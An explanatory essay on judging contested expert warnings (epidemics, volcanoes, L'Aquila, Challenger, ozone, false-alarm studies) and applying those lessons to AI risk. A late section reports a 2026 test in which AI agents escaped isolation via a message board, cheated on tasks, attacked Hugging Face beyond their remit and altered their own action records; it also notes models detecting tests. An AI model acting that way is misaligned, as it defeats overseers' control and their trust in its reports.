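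Human judgment could also compete with the models. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* describes two comparisons, one in Germany and Poland and one in the UK. People tended to predict COVID-19 cases better than the models did, but the combined models predicted deaths better. Deaths may be easier to model because they follow infections after a fairly regular delay, while cases depend more on how people behave. The results were the same when the researchers counted only forecasts from self-declared experts.

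### How British ministers used the advice

The first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, published in 2024, covered pandemic preparations before 2020. The inquiry's chair, the former judge Heather Hallett, concluded that ministers had heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and hadn't challenged it enough, and that groupthink had often weakened the advice.

In her Module 2 report of November 2025, which covered the decisions themselves, Hallett called the response "too little, too late". She thought SAGE, the government's main scientific advisory group, gave high-quality advice at great speed, but that ministers made its work harder by not stating their aims clearly. Epidemiologists could estimate how many infections a school closure would prevent, but they had no special authority on how to weigh those infections against lost education. Ministers who claimed to be "following the science"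 were therefore hiding a judgment of their own. Among other changes, Hallett recommended that SAGE recruit experts openly.

Hallett also criticised the idea of "behavioural fatigue", which contributed to the delay. In early March, some advisers and officials worried that people would tire of restrictions that began too soon, but she found that this idea had no basis in behavioural science. She cited modelling which suggested that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave. Like the Imperial projections, that number depends on assumptions about what people would otherwise have done, so it is much less certain than the finding that the government acted late.

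By 16 March the advisers wanted much stronger measures, and ministers would have saved lives by acting on that advice at once. A week or two earlier, ministers had more to gain from questioning the advice. British modellers then thought that infections doubled about every five days, which meant they would grow 2.6-fold in a week (2<sup>7/5</sup>). If infections doubled every three days, which proved closer to the truth, they would grow fivefold in a week (2<sup>7/3</sup>). Italy's published death toll rose from 233 on 7 March to 1,266 on 13 March, doubling about every two and a half days. Ministers could have worked out that rate themselves and asked why Britain's epidemic should grow half as fast.

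## Contested warnings about eruptions, earthquakes and technology

Officials in an epidemic can adjust restrictions as new figures arrive. People who live below a restless volcano either leave or stay, and officials may have to choose for them while scientists still disagree about what the volcano will do. Officials in the Caribbean once ordered an evacuation that proved unnecessary, and nine years later officials in Colombia did not evacuate people in time before a deadly eruption.

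### Guadeloupe and Nevado del Ruiz

La Soufrière, a volcano on the French island of Guadeloupe, exploded on 8 July 1976 after a year of increasing earthquakes. Scientists disagreed about whether steam was only throwing out old rock or fresh magma was rising, which might produce a blast like the one that killed about 28,000 people on nearby Martinique in 1902. Claude Allègre, who ran the Paris institute that monitored the volcano, feared such a blast. Haroun Tazieff, France's best-known volcanologist, thought an evacuation was needless, and the two argued in public.

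As Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues (2015) recount in *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)*, someone then reported "fresh glass" in the ash, a sign of new magma near the surface. On 15 August, before anyone knew the report was mistaken, the authorities ordered about 70,000 people to leave, and they stayed away for four to six months. The major eruption never came and nobody died. The evacuation cost an estimated 60% of the island's yearly economic output, and many residents still consider it unnecessary.

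Tazieff was right about the outcome, as The Independent's *Obituary* of him says, but that doesn't show that the evacuation was a mistake. Komorowski and colleagues describe a later reconstruction in which experts used the signs available in 1976 to estimate the probabilities for 31 August. The experts gave a 50% chance of no eruption and about a 40% chance of one with fresh magma. If only one in ten such eruptions had killed everyone in the evacuated area, staying would have killed 0.4 × 0.1 × 70,000 = 2,800 people on average. The experts knew how the crisis had ended, which may have influenced their estimates. Feuillard, Allègre and colleagues (1983), in *The 1975–1977 crisis of la Soufrière de Guadeloupe (F.W.I.)*, called the crisis a "still-born magmatic eruption", meaning that magma rose but stopped. That would mean the danger was real, though Allègre was not a neutral judge.

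People can also call an evacuation a false alarm too early. Twenty years after Guadeloupe's evacuation, the Los Angeles Times' *Volcanoes: Eruption Roulette* suggested that the island's experience might be repeated on Montserrat, where another volcano was becoming active. In June 1997 that volcano killed 19 people in an area the authorities had closed, and it later buried much of the capital.

In Colombia, officials did less even though the scientists agreed far more. Climbers on Nevado del Ruiz noticed earthquakes and gas in late 1984. According to the National Academies' *Preeruption Awareness and Preparedness*, a United Nations scientist recommended seismographs, a risk map and an evacuation plan in March 1985. By August the seismographs were recording up to 20 earthquakes a day, and Colombia's geological institute pointed out that such earthquakes had accompanied large eruptions about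 25% of the time. Its October and November maps showed mud covering the whole town of Armero if the volcano erupted. A mudflow had crossed the site in 1845 and killed 1,000 people.

Members of Congress complained that the warnings might frighten the public, although the National Academies' researchers later found no sign that they had. On 13 November ash began to fall. The regional emergency committee met at 5 p.m., asked the police to prepare for floods, and discussed meeting two days later to refine its plans. The Red Cross then reported that conditions had returned to normal. The volcano erupted that night, melting snow and ice. The resulting mud took more than two hours to reach Armero, but the official warning never reached the residents, most of whom were in bed. The National Academies' *Executive Summary* gives estimates of 20,000 to 24,000 deaths there.

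Florida International University's *Mount Pinatubo vs Nevado del Ruiz* quotes the geologist Barry Voight, who concluded that the authorities had been unwilling to accept the burden of an early evacuation or a false alarm. They had some reason to hesitate, because nobody could say when the eruption would come, and geologists who climbed to the summit the day before saw no clear sign of it. The 25% was also lower than the 40% that experts later gave for Guadeloupe. But an eruption was almost certain to destroy Armero, and its people could have saved themselves by walking uphill. They needed a siren and a practised route much more than months in temporary housing. With those in place, several false alarms would have caused the town very little disruption.

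### From "unlikely" to "no danger"

In early 2009, a swarm of small earthquakes worried residents of the Italian city of L'Aquila. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, claimed he could predict a large one from radon gas. He had already raised a false alarm about the town of Sulmona. On 31 March, the national Civil Protection Department brought six experts to L'Aquila to assess the danger and calm the public.

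According to the minutes, the experts thought a large earthquake was unlikely in the short term but couldn't rule one out. That was correct, since most earthquake swarms die away, but it didn't tell people how much the swarm had raised the risk. Suppose the chance of a destructive earthquake in an ordinary week is 1 in 100,000 and a swarm raises it to 1 in 1,000. The risk is still low, but it's a hundred times higher than usual, and people in old stone houses might reasonably sleep elsewhere for a few nights.

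The department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television reporter before the meeting that scientists saw no danger, because the small shocks were releasing energy. He agreed when the reporter suggested that everyone have a glass of wine. His reasoning was wrong, because it takes about a thousand earthquakes of magnitude 4 to release as much energy as one of magnitude 6. On 6 April, an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed 309 people. Relatives of some victims testified that their families would normally have gone outside after the tremors that night, but had stayed in because of the reassurance.

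In October 2012, a judge convicted the six experts and De Bernardinis of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The prosecutors had accused the seven of assessing and explaining the risk badly, but scientists around the world protested that nobody can predict earthquakes. In 2014, an appeal court held only De Bernardinis responsible for the false reassurance. It acquitted the six experts and cut his sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld the decision in 2015.

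The officials had good reason to reject Giuliani's predictions, but they responded with a claim that had just as little support. As in the British beef case, residents who wanted to defer to the experts never heard their conclusions.

### Engineers and managers

On the evening before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, asked NASA to wait. They feared that rubber seals in the boosters would stiffen in the cold and let hot gas escape. The coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and the forecast was for temperatures near or below freezing. NASA's managers disputed the evidence. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. The shuttle broke up after 73 seconds, killing all seven people on board.

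The engineers were right, but they presented their case badly. They concentrated on flights with damaged seals, and since one of these had been on a warm day, cold didn't look decisive. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights without damage:

| Temperature of the seals | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F (17°C) or below | 4 | 0 |
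| 66°F (19°C) or above | 3 | 17 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of the 24 flights would all be among the seven with damage is

(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.3%

A manager who knew nothing about rubber could have asked to see the uneventful flights.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100, while managers gave figures as low as 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The engineers made better estimates partly because they had seen the damaged parts, so their accuracy is no reason to prefer the more worried side in every dispute.

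### When nothing happens

Many old computer programs stored years as two digits, so engineers warned in the 1990s that the programs would mistake the year 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. People disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the warnings were a hoax.

The quiet New Year can't settle the argument. Suppose someone thought there was an even chance that unrepaired computers would cause a disaster, and that repairs had a 90% chance of preventing it. After the quiet night, the probability that the warning was right falls only to

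(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 47%

Countries that did little to prepare for the Y2K bug are better evidence of whether the spending was needed. Sceptics point out that Italy and Russia spent far less than the United States and also had few problems. Defenders of the spending reply that these countries relied less on old software and benefited from repairs that suppliers had made elsewhere. The comparison suggests that some of the money was wasted, but not that all of it was.

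The warning about the ozone layer is easier to judge, because scientists could measure what was happening in between. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light:

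Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

Manufacturers called the theory that CFCs destroy ozone unproven, and at first it was. The United States still banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Forecasts of eventual ozone loss then fluctuated, and the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate from roughly 16% in 1979 to 2–4% in 1984. In 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had already fallen by more than 30%, which no model had predicted. Governments agreed in Montreal in September 1987 to halve CFC use, some months before an international panel confirmed that CFCs had caused the loss. Governments later banned CFCs almost entirely.

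The chemists were right about the mechanism of ozone loss, but their forecasts of its amount were at first too high and then too low. Governments didn't need an accurate forecast to act sensibly. They started with spray cans, which had cheap substitutes, and wrote the treaty so that they could tighten it as evidence arrived. Chlorine in the upper atmosphere has since declined and the ozone layer has begun to recover, so in this case acting on the warning didn't destroy the evidence for it.

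### Ehrlich's famines

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who specialised in butterflies, predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. The famines of that decade killed a few million people at most, and world food production grew faster than population.

Defenders of failed warnings often say the warning prompted the action that averted the disaster. Ehrlich can't easily say this, because he wrote that the deaths would come "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", and because the new wheat and rice varieties that raised harvests were older than his book. India's wheat harvest rose by more than a third in the year the book appeared, so a reader could have started to doubt the forecast almost at once.

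In 1980 the economist Julian Simon offered to bet that raw materials would become cheaper. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals and notionally bought $200 worth of each. Ten years later all five had fallen in price after inflation, even though the world had gained more than 800 million people, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. The bet committed both men to a prediction that anyone could check. But it was about metals rather than famine, and Simon was lucky with the decade. Economists who later tested the same bet over every ten-year period since 1900 found that Ehrlich would have won most of them.

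### Counting the false alarms

Even a large collection of cases may not show how often warnings are right. In 2001 the European Environment Agency published *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, which described 14 hazards, including asbestos, CFCs and BSE, about which people had ignored early warnings. It chose well-known hazards whose effects scientists already understood. The editors had also asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but found none suitable. The agency's *Introduction* (2013) to a second volume treats the lack of such examples as a gap in the first.

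Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of that second volume, tried to fill it. They searched the literature and interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks. This gave them 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from a handful of books critical of regulation. They counted a case as genuine only if a regulator had acted to reduce the suspected risk, and if later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67–95%) that the risk wasn't there. Their list sorts the 88 as follows:

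| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three genuine cases were the American swine flu programme of 1976, restrictions on irradiated food, and the US government's decision to have farmers plant extra maize in 1971 because of a maize disease. Hansen and Tickner don't think officials were foolish even in these cases. Saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, for example, and nobody could have known in 1977 that the mechanism didn't apply to people.

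The review undermines the lists of false alarms it examined, which had included acid rain and second-hand smoke. But Hansen and Tickner also conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings, and their data don't establish this. The four genuine false alarms are 5% of the 88 cases, but the share would be 41% if all 32 unsettled cases turned out to be harmless. The MMR scare doesn't count as a false alarm in the review because regulators stood by the vaccine, but it was one in the ordinary sense, and it persuaded many British parents not to vaccinate their children.

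Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier version of the review for labelling uncertain risks as real. He argued that it had treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and disputed statistical associations as known causes. If he is right, the method would have found few false alarms however many there were. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort some cases differently, but they stand by the overall result.

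Maynard, who reviewed the first volume in *Late lessons from early warnings*, doubted that anyone could properly collect cases of unnecessary precautions. He asked how one could ever tell that a precaution had been unnecessary. Companies abandon many drugs after worrying laboratory tests, and nobody finds out whether those drugs would have hurt anyone. He added that nobody can know how often regulators get things right.

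### Why famous cases mislead

Collections like these are biased in three ways. After a disaster, investigators search the files for anyone who predicted it, so ignored warnings become famous. When a predicted disaster does not happen, nobody holds an inquiry, and most mistaken warnings are forgotten. And when people act on a correct warning and prevent the disaster, the warning can look mistaken.

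The first two biases are easiest to see with invented numbers. Imagine 1,000 situations in which a disaster was possible and nobody took precautions:

| | Disaster | No disaster |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | 20 cases, 15 of them famous | 180 cases, 3 of them famous |
| **No warning** | 10 cases, 5 of them famous | 790 cases, none famous |

Of the 200 warnings, 20 (10%) were right, but someone who reads only about the famous cases will find that 15 of 18 (83%) were right. Correct warnings had a 75% chance of becoming famous and mistaken ones had a 1.7% chance, so counting only famous cases multiplies the odds that a warning was right by 45. A historian could correct for this by dividing the odds by 45, but she would need the forgotten cases to calculate that number. If there had been 1,800 mistaken warnings and the same three had become famous, the famous cases would look identical, although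 only about 1% of all warnings would have been right.

A writer for AIER, an American free-market think tank, makes the same complaint about Michael Lewis's popular books on people who foresaw disasters. Lewis picked his heroes because they had been right, but most people who make such predictions are wrong.

The third bias instead makes warnings look less accurate than they were. If officials had heeded eight of the 20 correct warnings and prevented those disasters, the full record would show only 12 disasters after 200 warnings, and warnings would seem to be right 6% of the time. Nobody knows how large any of these biases is, so there's no reason to expect them to cancel out. Even an accurate figure wouldn't settle whether to act on a warning, because that also depends on how burdensome the precaution is.

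A useful tally has to record every warning before its outcome is known. The US National Weather Service does this for tornadoes, and roughly 70% of its warnings are false alarms. Forecasters could issue fewer, but they would miss more tornadoes, and sheltering takes most people less than an hour.

Edward Lawless collected public alarms about technology from the years after the Second World War and published them in 1977, when many were still unresolved. A generation later, the sociologist Allan Mazur went back to 31 of these cases and judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken. These figures come from *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book in *Resources*, a magazine from the book's publisher. The valid share is 58%, though with so few cases the margin of error is about 17 percentage points either way. Lawless chose alarms that had made the news, so warnings that journalists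 ignored are missing.

Mazur also looked for signs that people could have used at the time to judge whether a warning was valid. Warnings were more often valid when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from a government official or a campaign group. They were also more often valid when the news wasn't already full of other health scares. Whether someone had hyped the story made no difference. These signs would have given readers in 1962 reason to doubt Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, which warned about DDT and other pesticides. She wrote as a journalist rather than for a research institution, and shortly after scares about contaminated cranberries and the drug thalidomide. Mazur counts the cranberry scare as false and the thalidomide one as true.

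## How far the past cases apply to AI

Officials who heard contested warnings about epidemics and volcanoes usually knew of similar past events, and they could get more evidence from a laboratory or a seismograph within days. A legislator who hears a warning about advanced AI has much less evidence to judge it by. She can still learn from Armero and the swine flu programme, as long as she doesn't use a method that depended on evidence nobody has about AI. The table compares the three dangers using rough judgments.

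| Feature | Epidemics | Volcanoes | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Four flu pandemics since 1900 | Many past eruptions | No past catastrophe |
| Tested causal model | Good for infection, weaker for behaviour | Partial, since rising magma often stops | Partial for capabilities, none for loss of control |
| Speed of feedback | Days to weeks | Hours for earthquakes, often centuries for eruptions | Months for capabilities, none for extinction |
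| Experts' independence from what they judge | Mostly good, but drug companies pay some of them | Very good | Often poor, since many build the systems |
| Cost of waiting for proof | Infections multiply within days | People may have only hours to leave | Unknown, possibly everything |
| Effect of a warning on the danger | Usually slows the spread | None on the eruption, large on the number of deaths | Could slow development or speed it up |

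### Base rates and causal models

An adviser in 1976 could have started from the three flu pandemics since 1900, a rate of about 4% a year, and raised that estimate because of the outbreak at Fort Dix. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no such starting point. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by researchers at the American think tank RAND, compares AI forecasting with planning for pandemics, where the important events are also too rare to correct forecasters regularly. The comparison is fair for the very worst pandemics, but forecasters can still learn much more from four cases than from none.

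Epidemiologists also have a tested account of how infections spread. They can calculate an epidemic's growth from how many people each patient infects and how soon, and they have compared such calculations with many real outbreaks. Yet British modellers still underestimated how fast infections were doubling in March 2020. AI forecasters face much larger uncertainties. They know that models trained with more data and computing power perform better by a fairly predictable amount. But to forecast a date for human-level AI, some of them have to assume how much computation the human brain does, and estimates of that differ by orders of magnitude.

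Even a correct date wouldn't show whether people would keep control of such a system. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain part of the difficulty in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers train a model on a mathematical objective, such as predicting the next word, which captures only part of what they want from it. They add safeguards afterwards, but these can fail in situations the developers didn't cover, such as requests in a language that was rare in the training data. Nobody can yet give a reliable numerical assurance that a system will avoid a particular kind of harm.

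### Feedback and independence

Researchers get quick feedback on what AI systems can do, but it can mislead them. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warm. The adjusted models became 10–30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as the originals on standard tests. AI models have also become better at telling a test from real use, a problem geologists don't have, because monitoring a volcano doesn't change how it behaves.

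Geologists can also bring their own seismographs, but outsiders who want to check an AI company's claims can't build their own leading model, because that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Even their tests may depend on the companies. RAND's researchers report that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems for testing AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed to it learned this only on the day OpenAI announced a model's score. Access may get worse. Of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to keep more of the best systems for coding and AI research to themselves.

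If the legislator ignored company experts for this reason, she would lose a lot of information, because they have seen systems that nobody else has. In 2009, WHO's advisers had conflicts of interest, but laboratories in many countries could confirm that the virus was spreading. She needs more organisations that can check what company experts say about AI in the same way.

### Waiting for proof

Governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, the harm may come first. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". In February 2026, they reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. At that pace, a yearly assessment would understate the length of these tasks by a factor of three by the time the next one appeared.

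How much harm a year's delay would do depends partly on how quickly AI would go from matching people to far surpassing them. Bostrom called this change slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes or days. If it's gradual, as Garfinkel expected, smaller failures should come first, and the legislator can treat AI more like an epidemic, making new decisions as evidence arrives. If it's fast, much of it could happen inside a company before outsiders noticed, and she is closer to the position of Armero's mayor on the evening of the eruption.

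### When the warning changes the danger

Warnings about AI could reduce the danger by persuading governments to regulate, or increase it by persuading companies and rival governments that the technology is worth racing for. RAND's researchers point to Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chip companies came to plan around it because they expected to fall behind if they didn't, so the forecast helped make itself true.

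A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose the risk would be 10% if nobody published a forecast, and let *x* be the published forecast in per cent. If each percentage point in the forecast leads people to cut the risk by half a point, an accurate forecast has to satisfy

*x* = 10 − 0.5*x*

which gives 6.7%. If each point instead makes the race more dangerous and adds half a point, the equation becomes *x* = 10 + 0.5*x*, and the accurate forecast is 20%. Two experts who agree about the technology could therefore publish figures that differ by a factor of three because they expect people to react differently. The legislator should ask them about those reactions, on which she may know more than they do.

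### Which lessons survive

Some lessons from past emergencies apply even when experts have no track record. President Ford could have asked each of the CDC's advisers for a probability and the assumptions behind it, and a legislator can ask AI researchers for the same. Their estimates will vary much more than the 2–20% that most of the flu advisers had in mind, so the assumptions matter more. She can also separate questions of fact from questions of policy, which British ministers failed to do when they claimed to be following the science. AI researchers can tell her what a system did in a test, but they have no special authority on how much economic growth is worth giving up to make it safer.

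The advice to seek dissent early also applies to AI, with some adjustment. Ford's staff left out the one adviser who had asked what evidence would justify stockpiling the vaccine. Dissenters on AI are hard to overlook because both camps publish constantly, so the legislator should look for people who criticise their own camp's arguments, such as a safety researcher who doubts that AI progress will be sudden. She should hear them before she drafts her bill.

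Someone deciding whether to defer to experts on AI risk can't calibrate them on frequent similar events, the method that works best for weather forecasters. She can score their forecasts of AI capabilities, but accuracy there may not carry over to forecasts of extinction. RAND's researchers also see no empirical basis for deciding whether to give more weight to AI researchers or superforecasters.

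Preparing now but waiting for a further sign before taking the most drastic step applies only partly to AI. Neustadt and Fineberg would have made the swine flu vaccine and waited for a second outbreak before using it. RAND's researchers similarly suggest that governments decide in advance which signs would make them reconsider their plans, such as AI systems completing weeks-long software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research. This works if outsiders can see the sign and have time to respond. But much of the evidence about automated research is inside the companies. RAND's researchers also admit that if AGI arrives within one to four years, as some company leaders expect, much of the preparation they recommend may come too late.

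### What to compare AI with

AI catastrophe has no base rate of its own, so people look for one in other events. Sceptics often choose earlier technologies, none of which has wiped out humanity. Even important ones, such as electricity, took decades to raise productivity. Someone who expects faster change can answer that no earlier technology could help people install it or design its successor. The record of survival is also slightly misleading, because nobody would be around to record an extinction. But people would have recorded technologies that nearly caused one, so the record is still some evidence of how dangerous new technologies are.

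Many earlier predictions about AI failed, which gives the legislator a reason to distrust confident dates. But most of them concerned when human-level AI would arrive, not what it would do. RAND's researchers cite a finding by Armstrong and Sotala that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts', but that finding rests on the error in their analysis that Grace reported in 2016. RAND discloses that language models did most of the drafting and that its researchers checked the facts. That doesn't show that a language model caused the mistake, but a legislator who relies on a careful summary may still inherit its errors.

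People who are more worried compare AI with a more capable species that displaces others. Many large mammals died out after humans reached their continents. Humans hunted them or took over their land, and didn't have to hate them to do so. Sceptics reply that people design AI and can test it and switch it off, whereas mammoths could do none of this with humans. Many species, including dogs and rats, have also done well alongside people. The comparison is a useful reminder that a capable competitor can do great harm while pursuing ordinary goals, but it can't show that AI systems will become competitors.

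The comparisons therefore mostly restate the disagreement. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool will compare it with other tools, and someone who thinks of it as an agent will compare it with other agents. The legislator can give each comparison some weight. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the risk is 0.1% if AI resembles earlier technologies and 30% if it resembles a new species. If she gives the species comparison a 10% chance of being the right one, the overall risk is

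0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 30% ≈ 3.1%

If she gives it 1%, the risk is about 0.4%. These results are close to the medians of the experts and the superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The match is a coincidence of the numbers chosen, but the example shows how two groups could reach very different estimates even if both thought the species comparison was probably wrong.

### Deferring to a narrow group

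In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025), two political scientists at Georgetown University, argue that policymakers have let too small a group make these choices for them. In May 2023, many AI researchers and company leaders signed a statement warning that AI could cause human extinction. Less than two weeks later, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, cited the warnings of "scientists and experts" when he proposed steps towards global governance of AI. Fisher and Severini object that he presented a divided field as if it agreed. They think experts' disagreements about the future of AI come largely from different views of history, on which computer scientists have no special expertise.

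One such disagreement is whether technological progress keeps accelerating or follows an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off at a ceiling. The two are hard to tell apart from early data. A standard S-curve falls below the matching exponential by a percentage equal to the percentage of the ceiling reached so far. At 5% of the ceiling, the gap is only 5%, which measurement error could easily hide. At 50%, the exponential is twice as high as the S-curve.

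Fisher and Severini give examples of forecasts that predicted too much growth or too little. In the 1900s, the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and concluded that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. A century later, Theodore Modis, a leading defender of S-curves, expected internet use to level off at about 72%, but in the United States it has since reached about 92%.

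They also argue that surveys can hide such assumptions. Bostrom relied on polls of experts for the dates in *Superintelligence*. In the more recent polls, only 31% of those invited replied, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run. If many respondents had absorbed the same theory of accelerating progress, Bostrom was partly presenting that theory to his readers as survey evidence.

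Guterres asked governments to take the warnings seriously, which makes sense even if most experts doubt them. Fisher and Severini say that anyone who is certain AI will transform society must defend several difficult claims about intelligence and history. But a legislator needs only a modest probability of such a change to justify precautions. Fisher and Severini also accept that the public has good reason to defer to experts on technical questions, such as whether current methods can keep improving. They would add philosophers and historians to the discussion. That would probably make the experts less likely to share the same errors, though Adams's forecast suggests that historians can get carried away too.

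Legislators don't need to settle whether a machine can be genuinely intelligent, because an AI system can do damage either way.

### What the attack on Hugging Face adds

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a cybersecurity test. It meant to isolate the agents from each other, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. Some of the test's tasks were impossible by mistake, and many agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. About 700 attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, even though agents recognised that this was outside their task. METR thinks the main purpose was to find out how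 the automated scorer worked. Some agents also altered records of their own actions, on a small scale.

Safety researchers had long predicted some of this behaviour, arguing that a system trained to get a good score might seek it in ways its developers never intended and might hide what it was doing. In February, Bengio and colleagues had reported that models were finding loopholes in tests more often. People can now compare the attack with what each side expected, a kind of feedback that the dispute about AI had mostly lacked.

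The incident involving the 700 agents doesn't show how often such incidents lead to extinction. The agents found the same message board and joined the same project, so they count as something close to one case rather than 700, and nobody died in it. Geologists at the Armero volcano could look up how often similar earthquakes had accompanied large eruptions, but nobody knows how often an incident like this one would lead to a catastrophe.

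The legislator can still revise part of her estimate. Suppose she gave a 20% chance to the view that capable systems tend to work around human control when it gets in the way of their task. She thinks the risk of extinction is 10% if this view is right and 0.1% if it's wrong, so her overall estimate is about 2.1%. If she considers the attack three times as likely under this view as under the alternative, the view's probability rises to 43% and her overall estimate to 4.3%. But the attack isn't evidence for or against the 10% figure, and her overall estimate depends almost entirely on that figure.

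A sceptic might choose a ratio much closer to 1, arguing that OpenAI set up a test badly, the agents did what the scoring encouraged, and engineers can fix both problems. But engineers had also intended the original isolation to work. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, which they define as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The attack doesn't clearly refute them, since activity on the message board fell sharply by the end of 13 July, but it makes their statement less reassuring.

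Most of what the public knows about the agents' reasoning comes from an investigation that OpenAI helped to shape. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the dates they could cover and could remove non-public information from what they published. METR took no payment but accepted computing credits worth about $400,000. It says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the published text notes otherwise. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. METR also admits that it made some decisions about the text partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators, though it stands by its findings.

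Redwood Research notes that, by OpenAI's own account, agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's systems continued after 13 July. Both were outside the investigation. OpenAI chose the dates to be investigated, which an airline wouldn't normally be allowed to do after an air accident. The legislator can therefore read what outsiders found about one week, but she has to trust OpenAI about what came before and after.

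### How advisory bodies handle disagreement

The legislator doesn't have to collect every expert's opinion herself, because several bodies now summarise the evidence for governments. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped produce. They include people who disagree strongly about p(doom). Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers, and Arvind Narayanan and Geoffrey Hinton were senior advisers. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of a panel that commented on drafts, but the writers had the final say.

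Bengio and colleagues describe a range of outcomes instead of voting on one. They consider it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will stall, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. They also make no specific policy recommendations, which keeps the facts separate from the decisions. The legislator can look up the research they cite and see which risks are supported by real-world evidence and which by laboratory studies or theory. She still has to trust their judgment about which studies matter, even though they lack much of the information that AI companies have. She also can't assume that Hinton or Narayanan agrees with any particular sentence, because the contributors don't necessarily endorse the whole text.

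*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) was instead written to summarise points of agreement, and it reports a high level of agreement on priorities. Summarising agreement is a sensible way to decide what to study next, but it would be a poor way to describe the risk, because a reader who sees only what everyone accepts can't tell how worried or sceptical the rest of the field is.

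The UN's International Scientific Panel on AI, whose members took their seats in 2026, has a mandate to improve scientific understanding of AI and inform the UN's discussions. At an event on 21 September, a journalist asked its members about Jacob Coxon's warning. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* quotes Joelle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, as saying that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, distinguished what scientists know about the risks from what they still disagree about and can only "plausibly extrapolate" from the evidence.

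The legislator can apply Bengio's distinction to any warning. The attack on Hugging Face is a documented event, while the claim that similar agents will one day escape control for good is an extrapolation. The distinction doesn't help her judge which extrapolations are plausible, so she still has to rely on experts for that. Some of those experts have interests of their own, as Barral's job shows. And because Bengio helps to lead both the UN panel and the *International AI Safety Report*, agreement between the two would be weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated groups.

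The Delphi study gives governments numerical estimates. In it, 272 experts put 18 of 24 AI risks above a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran the study in three rounds in late 2025. According to IDM, an Australian technology news site, the experts came from 37 countries, answered anonymously and saw each other's reasoning between rounds. This format should have reduced the pressure to agree that kept people quiet in 1976.

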